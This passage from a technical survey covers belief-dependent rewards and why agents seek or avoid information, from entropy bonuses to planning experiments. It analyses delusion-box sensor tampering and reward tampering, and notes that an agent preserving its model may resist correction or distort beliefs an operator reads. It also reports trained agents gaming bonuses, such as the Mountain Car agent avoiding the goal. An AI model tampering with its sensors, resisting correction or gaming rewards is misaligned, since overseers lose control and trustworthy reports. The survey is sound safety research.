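With λ = 1, the agent runs the machine until its chance of being sound falls to 2/3. With λ = 0.5 it stops at 0.8, and with λ = 0.1 it stops at about 0.999. The slope of entropy is infinite at certainty, so any positive entropy bonus makes some risk of a breakdown worthwhile. A concave bonus with a finite slope is safer. With a bonus of λb(1 − b), the agent leaves the machine alone unless λ is above 1.

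To keep its bonus, the agent must also avoid finding out what happened. Choosing at random whether to break the machine doesn't help if the agent remembers what it chose.

### Rewarding the belief to keep the sensor honest

An agent can also interfere with its sensor. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 whenever the display reads "sound". The agent can tape a picture of a "sound" reading over the display and get 1 every time, instead of the 0.5 it would average with the display uncovered. Ring and Orseau called a device for replacing one's own observations a *delusion box*, and argued that several kinds of agent would choose to use one.

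Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a belief reward as the remedy. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations. It then calculates its utility from the variables in that model, including hidden ones, and weights each possible value by its probability. The history includes the agent's own actions, so the model includes the tape. A taped display reads "sound" whether or not the machine is sound, so the reading is no evidence either way and the agent's belief stays at 0.5. Hibbard compares this to watching a film, which changes a person's beliefs about the story but not about the real world.

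With the linear reward ρ(b) = b, this removes the gain from taping but gives the agent no reason to leave the display alone, because its expected reward is 0.5 whether or not it tapes the display.

Hibbard's own agents do have such a reason. In one example, the environment has three yes-or-no variables, which follow a fixed cycle except that one of them flips with probability 0.01 at each step. The agent sees two of the variables, unless it uses a delusion box to overwrite what it sees, and earns 1 whenever its action matches the third. Using the box makes it miss the random flips, so its guesses get worse. In the other example, a variable keeps its value for four steps and is then redrawn at random. An agent that observes the variable can predict it on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, so it averages 0.875, compared with 0.5 for an agent that uses the delusion box.

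In both cases the agent is rewarded for a correct guess, so its reward is the convex, V-shaped one, which gives it a reason to leave the sensor intact. Hibbard gives a more general reason, that agents with model-based utility functions must "sharpen the probabilities" to maximize utility. This is too general, because an agent with a linear reward and nothing to decide gains nothing from sharper probabilities, and an agent rewarded for entropy would prefer the tape. Hibbard does say that the case rests on examples rather than a proof about a broad class of agents, and that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic environment no longer needs to observe it. An agent that can wreck its machine can make its own environment deterministic.

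The approach also requires the designer to know something about the world in advance. The agent learns its own model, so the designer can only describe what to look for ("John Smith", "healthy") and hope that something in the learned model matches the description. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which restates the proposal, adds that such a utility must be a function of the agent's entire history, because the model is also a function of that history. New evidence can therefore change the model from which the agent calculates its utility.

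### An agent that can change its own model

Taping over the display fails because the agent's model allows for the tape. The agent might instead change the model, for instance to one that gives "sound" a probability of 0.99 whatever the sensor reads. Hibbard proves that an agent won't change its utility function if it changes itself only for a strict improvement and nothing outside it can read or alter its program. But the agent in the proof learns its predictive model from its history rather than choosing it.

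*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) addresses this case. It uses diagrams of what influences what to find an agent's *instrumental goals*, meaning events that the agent can cause and that would in turn raise its reward. The agent can have an instrumental goal to influence its model only if a chain of influence runs from its action through the model to its reward, and even then it may not have one.

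The agents evaluate every possible future with their current model. Suppose an agent could switch to a new model under which it would believe "sound" with probability 0.99. A reward based on that belief would be 0.99. But the agent's current model predicts that the machine will be exactly as likely to be faulty as before, so the agent values the switch at 0.5, the same as leaving things alone.

What remains is how the agent will act later, and here Everitt and colleagues compare two designs:

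- An agent that expects its later self to act on whatever model it has by then may want to *preserve* its present model. A different model could lead to actions that the present one rates badly.
- An agent that plans as if its present model will choose all its later actions can be designed to have no instrumental goal to influence the model at all.

An agent can have reason to preserve its model simply because of notation. In one model, 90% confidence in the first of two states might be represented as (0.9, 0.1), and in another as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward function depends on the first number, replacing one model with the other reverses what the agent pursues, although nothing in the world has changed. An agent that foresees this can keep its model fixed or arrange for the reward function to change with the model.

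Both designs have problems. Further training also changes the model, so an agent that wants to preserve its model may resist correction. An agent without that goal would let its designers retrain it, but would make no effort to protect its model from damage.

Everitt and colleagues' result for the second design also requires that the reward function stay fixed and that the model be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If an operator reads the agent's confidence and decides which machines to scrap, the model is no longer private and the agent may gain by distorting it. The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent can seek out beliefs that the function misreads. Even when these conditions hold, the agent has an incentive to wreck the machine, because its current model correctly predicts that a wrecked machine will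 be faulty. Everitt and colleagues leave rewards for curiosity and other intrinsic objectives to later work.

### Choosing what to believe

Suppose the agent can choose the final belief on which its reward depends. With ρ(b) = b, a reading is still worth nothing on average, but choosing to believe that the machine is sound is worth 0.5, because the agent avoids the risk that a reading would lower b. A linear reward therefore doesn't prevent wishful thinking. An agent rewarded for negative entropy would choose to be certain of either state, and one rewarded for entropy would choose a belief of 0.5.

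Choosing a belief has a downside if the agent then acts on it. Deimen and Rivera Mora (2026), in *Blackwell Monotonicity and Motivated Reasoning*, model this with two selves. Self 1 sees the evidence, updates by Bayes' rule and then chooses a belief for Self 2. Self 2 accepts that belief and picks the action that looks best under it. Both receive the same reward, which may depend on the action, the state and Self 2's belief, but Self 1 calculates its expected value with the probabilities from its Bayesian update.

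In their example, a patient is in either decent or poor health. Surgery gives a reward of 2/3 in both cases. A minor treatment gives 1 if the patient's health is decent and 0 if it is poor. The patient also enjoys optimism, so assigning probability m to decent health gives an additional reward of √m − √0.5, which is concave in m.

An unconstrained patient has two sensible choices. One is to believe in decent health with probability 2/3, the highest belief at which Self 2 will still agree to surgery. The other is to be certain of decent health and have the minor treatment. If the honest probability is p, the two are worth

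2/3 + √(2/3) − √0.5 ≈ 0.776 and p + 1 − √0.5 ≈ p + 0.293

so the patient switches to the minor treatment when p is above about 0.48. A Bayesian patient switches at 2/3. Between these two values, the self-deceiving patient has a treatment that the evidence doesn't support, and considers the pleasant belief worth it.

This patient nevertheless welcomes every test. Each pair of a belief and an action that fits it has a fixed payoff in each state, so Self 1's expected payoff from the pair is linear in p. Self 1 chooses the best pair at each p, much as it would choose the best guess, and the maximum of linear functions is convex. Deimen and Rivera Mora use this to prove that an agent that can freely choose its belief never expects more information to make it worse off, whatever the shape of its reward.

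They then limit the choice. A "deductive" patient can believe anything that the evidence hasn't ruled out. Optimal expectations, Brunnermeier and Parker's 2005 model of wishful thinking, has this restriction. Applying the example's payoffs to a patient who starts at p = 0.5 gives these expected rewards:

| Patient | No test | Test that is right 90% of the time | Perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.667 | 0.709 | 0.626 |
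| Deductive | 0.793 | 0.984 | 0.626 |
| Free to believe anything | 0.793 | 0.984 | 1.034 |

The Bayesian patient accepts the 90% test because it helps in choosing a treatment, but refuses the perfect one because being certain of bad news would hurt too much. The deductive patient gains from the 90% test and would gain even more from one that is right 99.9% of the time, since either test still allows some hope after bad news. This patient also refuses a perfect test, because it would allow none. Only the patient who can deny anything accepts a perfect test, and after bad news this patient still assigns probability 2/3 to being in decent health.

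Deimen and Rivera Mora's main result is that more information never hurts, in any decision problem and with any belief-dependent reward, if and only if the set of available beliefs does not shrink as evidence rules out states. Evidence that rules out no states must leave the set unchanged. A Bayesian agent violates this condition because its only available belief changes with every piece of evidence. A deductive agent violates it only when evidence rules out a state, so if no observation can rule one out, more information never hurts the agent.

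The condition is necessary. If some observation would take away a belief that was available before, an agent that gets a reward of 1 for holding exactly that belief and 0 otherwise is better off not looking. This reward is artificial, and an agent can fail the condition without minding information in the problem it actually faces. For example, an optimist who can only raise the probability of decent health fails the condition, but does as well as a patient who can believe anything, because the patient in the example never wants to lower that probability.

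An agent of this kind that avoids information must therefore have limits on what it can make itself believe. Self-deception alone doesn't explain avoidance, because it can equally well explain why someone takes the test and ignores the result.

### Expecting to misread the evidence

An agent may also expect its belief to change in ways it doesn't choose and wouldn't endorse. In 1967 I. J. Good argued that someone who maximizes expected utility should always accept free evidence before a decision. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, replies that this argument assumes the agent is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. Even an agent that always updates correctly can have reason to doubt that it will, because it has read about base-rate neglect or seen its friends fall for the gambler's fallacy. Neth thinks rationality can't require anyone to be certain of an empirical claim about their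 own future.

In Neth's example, Ann knows that a fair coin will be flipped twice. She can bet on the second flip, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong, or she can decline. She can also see the first flip before deciding. The first flip doesn't affect the second, but she thinks there is a probability ε that seeing it will make her 90% confident that the second will land the opposite way. She would then bet, and by her present probabilities the bet loses 50 cents on average. Looking therefore costs her ε/2 dollars on average.

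In a second version the evidence is useful. The coin has an unknown bias, and after one heads Ann should give the next heads a probability of 2/3. She can bet $1 at even odds, or take a risky bet that wins $2 or loses $10. With correct updating, the look earns her 1/3 of a dollar. If she becomes overconfident and takes the risky bet, it loses her $2 on average. She should refuse to look if

(1 − ε)/3 − 2ε < 0, that is, if ε > 1/7

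(Neth has the overconfident Ann at 0.9, where the two bets are in fact equally good, so the example needs a confidence slightly above that.)

Neth then proves that if an agent has any doubt about how it will update, there is some decision for which it would rather not have free evidence. The proof constructs a bet that is favorable according to the mistaken belief and unfavorable according to the correct one. In the machine example, suppose the agent fears that a "sound" reading will raise its probability that the machine is sound to 0.99, when it should raise it to 0.9. Suppose it is also offered a bet that wins 1 if the machine is sound and loses 19 if it is faulty, which is worth taking only if that probability is above 0.95. At 0.99 the agent would accept, but by its present probabilities the bet loses 1 on average after a "sound" reading. If the agent makes this mistake after half of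 the "sound" readings, looking lowers its expected payoff by 0.25.

The theorem assumes that the mistakes are unrelated to which action is best. An agent whose errors leaned toward the truth might gain from them. Under the same assumption, Neth proves that doubt about updating never makes information more valuable. But the theorem establishes only that the agent should refuse information in *some* decision. In the second version of the example, Ann should still look if ε is below 1/7. The argument also assumes that Ann can't commit to a plan. If she could bind herself in advance to bet in the way that is best by her present probabilities, she could look safely.

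In all these cases the reward is an ordinary state reward, linear in the belief. Ann refuses a free look without having a concave belief reward. Neth offers the same explanation for blind grading, not checking a share portfolio every day, and refusing a blood test when small fluctuations in the results might lead to unnecessary treatment.

### What the prior must be like

Good's conclusion depends on both the agent's probabilities and how it updates them. Neth quotes Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2008), who knew of only one theory of rational choice that never requires or permits an agent to pay to avoid free data. That theory is Bayesian decision theory with a single, countably additive, proper prior, where "proper" means that the prior probabilities sum to 1.

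"Countably additive" means that when there are infinitely many separate possibilities in a list, the probability of the whole list is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose an agent believes that two whole numbers will each be drawn with every number equally likely. Each number must then have probability zero, although some number is certain to come up, so countable additivity fails. By symmetry, the agent can give probability 0.5 to the second number being larger. Once it sees the first number, say 4,000, it becomes certain that the second is larger, because only finitely many numbers are as small or smaller, and together they have probability zero. The same would happen with any first number, so the average-belief rule fails. Now suppose the agent is offered a bet that wins 1 if the second number is larger and loses 2 otherwise. It would decline the bet now but accept it after looking.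 By its current beliefs, accepting would lose 0.5 on average, so it would pay up to 0.5 not to look.

A "single" prior rules out agents that use a range of probabilities. Suppose such an agent has a fair coin and a second coin about which it knows nothing. Both are tossed out of sight, and someone offers to tell it whether they landed the same way. Before it hears the answer, its probability of heads on the fair coin is 0.5. If it hears "the same", that probability becomes the unknown probability of heads on the second coin, which could be anything from 0 to 1. This widening is called *dilation*. If the agent judges bets by the worst probability in the range, it would accept a bet on heads that wins 2 or loses 1 before it hears the answer and refuse it afterwards, so hearing the answer lowers its expected winnings by 0.5. *When Ignorance Is Bliss* argues that such an agent can do better by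 ignoring information, even relevant information. The cautious agent of robust statistics avoids the problem if it fixes its whole plan in advance, because the plan can ignore the observation, but not if it widens its range and becomes cautious again after each report.

In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) prefer decision theories that permit, rather than require, such an agent to avoid free evidence.

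### Optimists who avoid being disappointed

An agent's estimates can also be wrong from the start. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes that agents choose their goals by *expected prediction error*, the amount by which they expect results to exceed their own estimates. In reinforcement learning, the prediction error at each step is the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, minus the estimate for the present one. The discounted errors telescope, so if the estimates stay fixed, their expected total is

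U = V − V̂

where V is the true value of the agent's situation and V̂ is the agent's estimate of it. An agent that has mastered a goal gets nothing more from repeating it, since V̂ has caught up with V. It moves on to something it doesn't yet know how to do.

When estimates are too optimistic, U is negative. Gershman concludes that optimistic agents will tend to avoid information that might close the gap, and that pessimistic agents will seek it. For optimism, Gershman cites people at risk of Huntington's disease, who tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing. For pessimism, Gershman cites Kendall's 1974 experiment, in which pigeons could choose between food every time and food half the time. They preferred food half the time, but only when colored lights signaled in advance whether it was coming. Gershman hypothesizes that the delay before the food made the pigeons underestimate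 it, but does not measure their estimates.

The formula supports the prediction less directly than it seems to. Suppose an agent will earn 1 at the end of a task if its machine is sound, and it puts the chance of that at 0.8 when the true chance is 0.5. If a perfect test reveals the machine's condition early, the expected error is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 at that point and zero afterwards. Without the test, the expected error is zero until the end and then −0.3. The total is the same, even with discounting, because the estimates themselves are discounted. The optimistic agent gains by avoiding the test only if it stops counting errors before the machine's condition is revealed. It then avoids the −0.3 altogether, while a pessimist who puts the chance at 0.2 would miss a gain of 0.3 by avoiding the test. This fits a disease that may not appear for decades better than an exam result due next week.

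The optimist at 0.8 expects its belief after the test to average 0.8, so by its own probabilities the test won't disappoint it on average. If it knew that it was too optimistic, it could just lower its estimate. Its avoidance of the test must therefore be learned rather than come from correct Bayesian foresight. For instance, an agent that has often been disappointed by such tests may have learned to avoid them without correcting the estimates that led to the disappointment.

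Gershman argues that this objective is hard to exploit by self-deception. If an agent made everything seem rewarding, its estimates would rise as well and its prediction errors would vanish. But U also rises when V̂ falls, so an agent that could set its own estimates would make them as low as possible, and outcomes would then exceed them. Gershman replies that an agent that inflates its errors, say by learning more slowly, will lose value, and he gives value some weight of its own in a combined objective.

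Optimism and a concave reward can each explain why an agent avoids a test, but they predict different behavior after someone corrects the agent's estimate. An optimist told that the true chance is 0.5 no longer has a disappointment to avoid, whereas an agent with a strictly concave reward and no use for the result would still refuse the test at 0.5.

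## What simulated planners do when they are given a belief reward

A proof about a single observation can show whether an agent prefers to seek or avoid information, but it is little help in predicting what the agent will do over dozens of steps. To find out, researchers can specify a complete model and reward, have an algorithm compute a plan, and run the plan in simulation. Because the model is complete, the agent has nothing to learn about how its world works, so if the algorithm finds a good plan, the agent's behavior shows which actions the reward encourages.

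### The same grid with the sign of the reward reversed

*ρ-POMDPs have Lipschitz-Continuous ε-Optimal Value Functions* (Fehr, Buffet and colleagues, 2018) describes a task that works with either a convex or a concave reward. An agent moves around a 3 × 3 grid of black and white cells, and leaving by one edge brings it back at the opposite edge. It starts with no information about its position. Each move succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the agent stays put. The agent always sees the color of its cell.

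The reward depends on the agent's belief about its column. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities it gives to the three columns, the convex version is

ρ(b) = |p₁ − 1/3| + |p₂ − 1/3| + |p₃ − 1/3|

This reward is 0 when the agent has no idea which column it is in and 4/3 when it is certain. Negating it makes it concave, so the agent does best by not knowing its column.

In *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning*, Thomas, Hutin and Buffet (2021) ran both versions for 200 episodes of 40 actions each, with a discount factor of 0.95. Their main planners use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates thousands of possible futures before each action, mostly for the actions that look best so far. The table gives the average total reward and, in brackets, its size as a share of the total the agent would receive if it were certain at every step.

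| Planner | Rewarded for knowing its column | Rewarded for not knowing its column |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 16.69 (72%) | −16.91 (73%) |
| One step ahead | 21.62 (93%) | −4.57 (20%) |
| Three steps ahead | 21.72 (93%) | −3.95 (17%) |
| Monte Carlo search | 21.73 (94%) | −3.04 (13%) |

An agent that moves at random learns a lot about its position, because it observes colors whether or not it seeks them. The agent with the concave reward avoids most of this information. The proofs predict the direction of this difference, but measuring its size required a simulation.

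The concave version rewards an agent for its own uncertainty, but it doesn't test whether the agent would turn down a reading, because the agent can only choose where to go. It can stay uncertain by visiting cells whose colors give it little information, or by making moves that may fail and so leave it less sure of its position. The scores don't distinguish between the two.

### Planning when the reward is not convex

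Storing the value function as planes works only if the function is convex. Fehr and colleagues replaced convexity with a *Lipschitz* condition, meaning that the reward changes by at most a constant λ times the distance between two beliefs. They proved that the value function is then also Lipschitz for any finite number of steps. The value at one belief therefore bounds the value at every other belief. These bounds form cones instead of planes, and the planner adds cones until its upper and lower bounds nearly meet at the starting belief.

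The guaranteed constant can nearly double with each further step when the discount factor is 0.95, making the cones so steep that they give almost no information about other beliefs. In the task that rewards not knowing the column, the gap between the bounds starts at 26.7, and the guaranteed method had only reduced it to 13.7 after ten minutes. A second method starts with a guessed small constant and doubles it whenever the bounds contradict each other. It reduced the gap to 0.1 in four seconds, but it can stop at a constant that is too small, which makes its bounds wrong.

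This work is now mostly of historical interest. Fehr and colleagues reported running times and bounds but did not describe what the agents did. They also required the reward to be Lipschitz continuous, which excludes negative entropy and rewards that jump. Thomas and colleagues do not need a Lipschitz constant. Given enough time, one of their planners approaches the best plan for any bounded reward, and the other does so for any reward that is bounded and continuous.

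In one simulation, a museum guard tracks a visitor across 16 locations by switching on one camera at a time. The guard's reward jumps to 1 whenever it is more than 80% sure where the visitor is. Choosing cameras at random scored 1.71, looking one step ahead scored 6.30, looking three steps ahead scored 6.78, and Monte Carlo search scored about 6.6. Looking more than one step ahead adds little here because every picture is useful by itself.

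Looking further ahead adds much more when the agent must first do something that brings no information. In another task, a robot camera looks for an object in one of four zones. Its pictures are right 80% of the time with a clean lens and 55% with a dirty one. Every planner gets the same convex reward, the fall in entropy. The one-step planner scored 0.19, so it gathered less information than an agent acting at random, which scored 0.39. Planners that looked further ahead scored about 0.8. Cleaning the lens and turning to another zone bring no immediate reward, so a one-step planner has no reason to do either.

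### When the planner misjudges its future beliefs

Thomas and colleagues also built a task where the agent chooses between a convex and a concave reward. The agent lives in a looped corridor with one colored cell and can declare itself "found" or "lost". If H is the entropy of its belief about its location and H_max is the largest possible entropy, "found" gives a reward of H_max − H and "lost" gives 3H. The best plan is to declare itself lost and then move about until it no longer knows where it is.

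The one-step planner never does this. Switching to "lost" while certain brings no immediate reward, so the planner keeps its certainty. It scored 31.23 in every run, exactly the total reward for 40 steps of perfect certainty in a corridor of six cells. The three-step planner, which has the same reward, gave up its certainty and scored 61.75.

Monte Carlo search could fail in the same way, for a less obvious reason. It estimates each future belief from a sample of simulated states, called particles. With one second of computing per action, its score depended heavily on how many extra particles it used in each simulated future:

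| Extra particles | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31.23 |
| 5 | 31.87 |
| 10 | 39.68 |
| 100 | 59.50 |

A belief estimated from one particle looks like certainty. Larger samples are better, but their estimates still scatter around the true belief, and Jensen's inequality applies to this scatter as it does to an observation. The planner therefore tends to overrate convex rewards and underrate concave ones. But using more particles can also lower the planner's score. With a setting that made the search explore more widely, the planner scored 59.86 with one extra particle and only 31.23 with 100, probably because the larger sample left time for a tenth as many simulations.

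So a planner's behavior is evidence about its reward only if the planner has nearly solved the problem. Someone who watched the agent that scored 31.23 would reasonably conclude that it was rewarded for certainty.

The problem is worse when observations are continuous, because simulated futures almost never produce the same observation twice. According to Benchetrit and colleagues, one older planner therefore visits each future belief only once, which leaves it with hardly any estimate of uncertainty. Their own planner extends Thomas and colleagues' approach from discrete to continuous problems. They prove a lower bound on how often it revisits each belief, so its estimates improve with time. It also updates the entropy as particles arrive instead of recalculating it, which reduces the computation for this step by orders of magnitude. *Previous Knowledge Utilization In Online Anytime Belief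 Space Planning* (2024) also covers continuous problems with general belief rewards. *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2026) describes existing tree-search planners for continuous problems in general, not just those with belief rewards, as having no dedicated way to guarantee their performance.

### Teams that pool what they have seen

Lauri, Pajarinen and Peters (2019), in *Information Gathering in Decentralized POMDPs by Policy Graph Improvement*, planned for robots that can't communicate until the task is over. The robots then pool their readings and receive a reward equal to the negative entropy of their combined belief, in bits, minus any penalties from during the task.

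In one task, two air vehicles track a target that is in one of four places and is either friendly or hostile, so the team starts with 3 bits of uncertainty. Each vehicle can use a free camera, which works best at short range, or a radar, which works best at long range but carries a penalty and may reveal the vehicle. In the other task, two rovers examine four sites that are each in one of two conditions, so they start with 4 bits of uncertainty. A rover measuring alone is wrong 20% of the time, but two measuring the same site together are wrong at most 5% of the time. They have to arrange to meet without communicating.

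| Task and number of steps | Computed plan | Best single action, repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Air vehicles, 2 steps | −1.919 | −1.945 |
| Air vehicles, 5 steps | −1.725 | −1.932 |
| Rovers, 2 steps | −3.495 | −3.479 |
| Rovers, 5 steps | −2.977 | −3.472 |

With only two steps, the rovers don't have time to do better than taking measurements where they already are, but with five, a coordinated plan increases the team's reward by about half a bit.

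Lauri and colleagues also proved a version of Araya-López and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 for teams and used it to speed up planning. A fixed plan's value is convex in the combined belief, so the planner can replace a long list of beliefs with their average without overestimating that value. For the five-step rover task, this cut the time for one round of improvement from 159 seconds to 32 without making the plans noticeably worse. An exact method could not get beyond three steps in two hours. Later work converted such tasks into guessing tasks, so planners built for ordinary state rewards can now handle them.

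### A bonus for a planner that ignores its own future learning

A designer may also add a belief reward to correct a defect in the planner. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) analyzes such a case in *active inference*, a model of behavior, popular in neuroscience, where an agent chooses actions by their *expected free energy*. In the usual form, the agent maximizes the sum of an ordinary reward for the observations it prefers and the expected information gain. But when it predicts its future beliefs, it leaves out the observations it will make on the way. It therefore plans as if it will never learn anything, although it does update its belief when an observation arrives.

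The earlier repair decision, which gives a reward of 1 if it is right, shows what goes wrong. This time, a reading from the 90% sensor subtracts 0.1 from the reward, and information gain is measured in nats.

| | Belief 0.5 | Belief 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide now | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Read first: true expected reward | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Read first: planner that ignores learning | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Read first: same planner with the bonus | 0.768 | 0.946 |

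At 0.5, the planner that ignores learning refuses a reading whose benefit well exceeds the penalty for taking it, and the bonus corrects this mistake. At 0.9, the reading can't improve the decision, but the bonus makes the agent take it despite the penalty.

Wei compares the planners by their *regret*, the total reward that a policy loses on average compared with the best possible policy. Let G be the average information gain per step under the best policy, R the largest reward for a single action, and C a limit on how far the planners stray from the situations that the best policy reaches. For the planner that ignores learning, Wei's upper limit on the regret contains the term

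(C + 1) γRG / (1 − γ)²

and the bonus reduces the limit by

(C + 1) G / (1 − γ)

The repair reduces the term by a fraction (1 − γ)/(γR), which is only about 5% when γ = 0.95 and R = 1. This lowers the upper bound on the regret, but doesn't prove that the regret itself is lower.

The assumptions are also strong. The first is that the planner with the bonus chooses at least as well, on a certain average measure, as the planner without it, which is part of what one would like to find out. The second is that every step brings at least 2 nats of information, or about 2.9 bits. The machine can never supply more than 1 bit, and no fixed unknown with finitely many possible values could supply 2 nats at every step forever. Wei calls the assumptions conservative and notes that in many practical problems the uncertainty disappears within a few steps, after which the planners hardly differ.

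In a newer version of active inference, the agent anticipates its own learning. Its ordinary reward then already includes everything useful about an observation, so the bonus may distract it from its task unless the designer gives the bonus a small weight.

Wei also proves that the reward with the bonus is concave in the agent's belief before the reading. An agent that already knows more gains less from the next reading. This concavity doesn't give the agent a reason to avoid information, because the earlier result about avoidance applies to a reward that is concave in the belief after the reading.

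### Keeping someone else uncertain

Privacy is the most natural use for a reward that favors uncertainty. *Smoother Entropy for Active State Trajectory Estimation and Obfuscation in POMDPs* (Molloy and Nair, 2021) studies how to control a system to help or hinder someone reconstructing the system's whole path through a series of states. It measures success by the entropy of the path, given every measurement and action.

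The path matters because adding up an observer's uncertainty at each moment can overstate their uncertainty about the whole path. Suppose a person is in one of two rooms and never moves. An observer who knows only this has 1 bit of uncertainty at each of ten moments, but also only 1 bit about the whole path, because a single glimpse would reveal where the person was at all ten moments. In Molloy and Nair's simulations, planning with path entropy made paths easier to reconstruct than the alternatives they tried when the goal was to reveal the path, and harder when the goal was to hide it.

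The observer in this model sees the same measurements and actions as the system's controller, so the controller can't keep the observer uncertain without staying uncertain itself. This matches the case in the betting example where the rival knows everything the agent knows.

Molloy and Nair call one of their results surprising: the problem of hiding the path can be written with a *convex* reward, so standard planners can solve it. Wei's calculation helps to explain why. On average,

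path entropy = initial entropy + Σ (uncertainty added by each move − information gained from each reading)

The uncertainty that a move adds is linear in the belief before the move. The information gain is concave in that belief, so subtracting it gives a convex function. This convexity doesn't mean that the controller seeks to be observed, since the formula penalizes each reading. The curvature of a reward predicts whether an agent seeks or avoids a reading only if the reward is for the belief after the reading and the reading changes nothing else in the total reward.

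*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) completely separates the agent's belief from the observer's. The agent knows the true state and what the observer has seen, and its reward can depend on the observer's belief. The paper mostly uses this to make robots easier to understand. In one simulation, the robot takes a longer route that keeps it in view, so the observer can tell where it is going. Here the shape of the reward affects what the agent shows the observer, but it gives the agent no reason to avoid looking at anything, because a private reading would not change the observer's belief.

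None of these experiments tests the simplest prediction for concave rewards, that an agent will decline a free reading. In the grid, the corridor, and Molloy and Nair's model, readings arrive automatically, and Lepers and colleagues' agent already knows everything.

### A learned value function can have the wrong shape

In *Convex Is Back*, Koutas, Hettegger and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to estimate the value of each belief and action, though they still compute beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule. Their rewards are ordinary state rewards, so the true value function is convex, and they ask whether building convexity into the training helps. They either restrict the network to convex functions or penalize it during training where its estimates violate convexity.

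Koutas and colleagues tested networks on a standard problem where a tiger waits behind one of two doors. The reward is 10 for opening the safe door, -100 for opening the other and -1 for listening. With perfect hearing, 193 of 200 ordinary networks learned the best plan, compared with 178 under the convexity penalty that Koutas and colleagues recommend and 68 under a strict convexity restriction. Convexity didn't help the networks learn this game, but it did help the successful agents when they had to play with hearing that was only 60 to 90% accurate. In training they had met no beliefs except 0.5 and certainty, and the convex networks were better at estimating the values in between. In a larger task, where a robot looks for valuable rocks, the penalty improved results under both the training conditions and new ones. By Theorem 3.1, the same penalty would suit a convex belief reward, but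 with a concave one it could teach the network the wrong shape.

Koutas and colleagues also plotted the value functions of six ordinary networks, and most of the functions were not convex. Where a value function is concave, an agent that relies on it can expect to lose from a free reading. A trained agent might therefore avoid information because of an error in its estimates, even if its reward is not concave. Planning experiments can't show how often this happens, because they supply an accurate model, a Bayesian belief and a reward that the agent maximizes directly, and a trained system may have none of these.

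## What trained agents do when confidence, surprise or information gain is rewarded

A trained agent learns its behavior from rewards, and often nothing inside it clearly counts as a belief. Its designers therefore reward something they can measure, which may be a Bayesian belief, the probabilities a neural network gives to its own possible outputs, or a prediction error, the gap between what the agent forecast and what it then saw. The results about curvature assume a Bayesian belief, so whether they apply to an experiment depends on what its designers rewarded.

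### What an agent knows and where it stands

Lidayan and colleagues, whose theorems on added rewards came up earlier, also explain what such rewards are for. They treat learning as a planning problem in which the agent's situation consists of its physical state s and its history h, which is everything it has observed so far. Let V(s, h) be the best total reward the agent can expect from there, and let h₀ be the history it started with. Then

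V(s, h) = V(s, h₀) + [V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)]

They call V(s, h₀) the *value of opportunity*. It is what the position is worth to an agent that has learned nothing yet. The part in brackets is the *value of information*, which is what the agent's experience adds.

Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Eating the weed gives a reward of 21 per step. Crawling to a nearby bush gives a reward of −5, and eating the bush gives 150 per step with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.95, eating the weed forever is worth 420, but checking the bush and coming back if it is empty is worth 600, which is therefore the value of opportunity on the weed. If the caterpillar learned that the bush was rich, it could expect 2,845, so that news is worth 2,245. If it learned that the bush was empty, it could expect only 420, so that news is worth −180. The expected value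 of the news is 62.5, so it is worth having even though it is bad nine times in ten.

Many learning algorithms would never check the bush, because they compare fixed ways of behaving as if they would learn nothing while following them, and moving to the bush permanently is worth only 280. The planner that ignored its own future learning had the same fault. In both cases, designers add a bonus for gaining information.

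Such a bonus should speed up learning without changing what the agent finally learns to do. The earlier form γφ′ − φ always leaves the final behavior unchanged, and the potential φ can be any function of the agent's history. Lidayan and colleagues prove that no other form guarantees this. For any other bonus, they build a task in which the agent maximizes the total of reward and bonus by giving up some of the real reward. The proof must also account for rewards being part of the history, since a bonus could then act as evidence and change what the agent believes. They prevent this by giving the bonus to the training procedure and leaving it out of the agent's observations.

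The function φ could be the certainty of a Bayesian belief, but the experiments use a simpler function. In one experiment, an agent gets ten pulls on two levers, one that pays out with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.1. A payout on the first pull should raise a Bayesian's belief that it has found the better lever from 0.5 to 0.9, as a reading from the machine's sensor does. The agent is a neural network with a memory, and an outer algorithm adjusts it over many such games.

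Lidayan and colleagues measure regret, the expected payouts the agent loses by not always pulling the better lever. Pulling at random loses 4 payouts over ten pulls. Early in training, the network switched levers too often. Its regret fell faster with a potential equal to the number of times it had pulled whichever lever paid out first, and it still converged on the best strategy. When the same number was given directly as a bonus, the network learned to stay with the first lever that paid, whatever happened afterwards. This network never reached the lowest possible regret, because a payout on the first pull comes from the poor lever one time in ten, and every further pull of that lever loses another 0.8 payouts on average.

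In another experiment, only one of 100 levers pays, and it pays 10. An agent with a potential that counted the different levers it had tried explored more than an agent with no bonus, then settled on the right lever. An agent whose bonus was ten times the entropy of its last ten pulls never settled. One stray pull in ten lowers the real reward by an average of 1 per pull but adds at least 3.25 to the bonus. (This is the entropy of the agent's actions, so the agent can know perfectly well which lever pays and still earn the bonus.)

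Mountain Car is a standard test in which a car must rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough momentum to reach a flag on the hill. The reward is −1 per step for at most 200 steps, so the car loses less by reaching the flag sooner. Lidayan and colleagues first added a bonus of four times the car's distance from the lowest point. The car learned to swing higher early on, but later it learned to avoid the flag. The bonus exceeds the penalty when the car is more than 0.25 from the lowest point, so a car that swings high enough earns more by staying in the valley than by reaching the flag.

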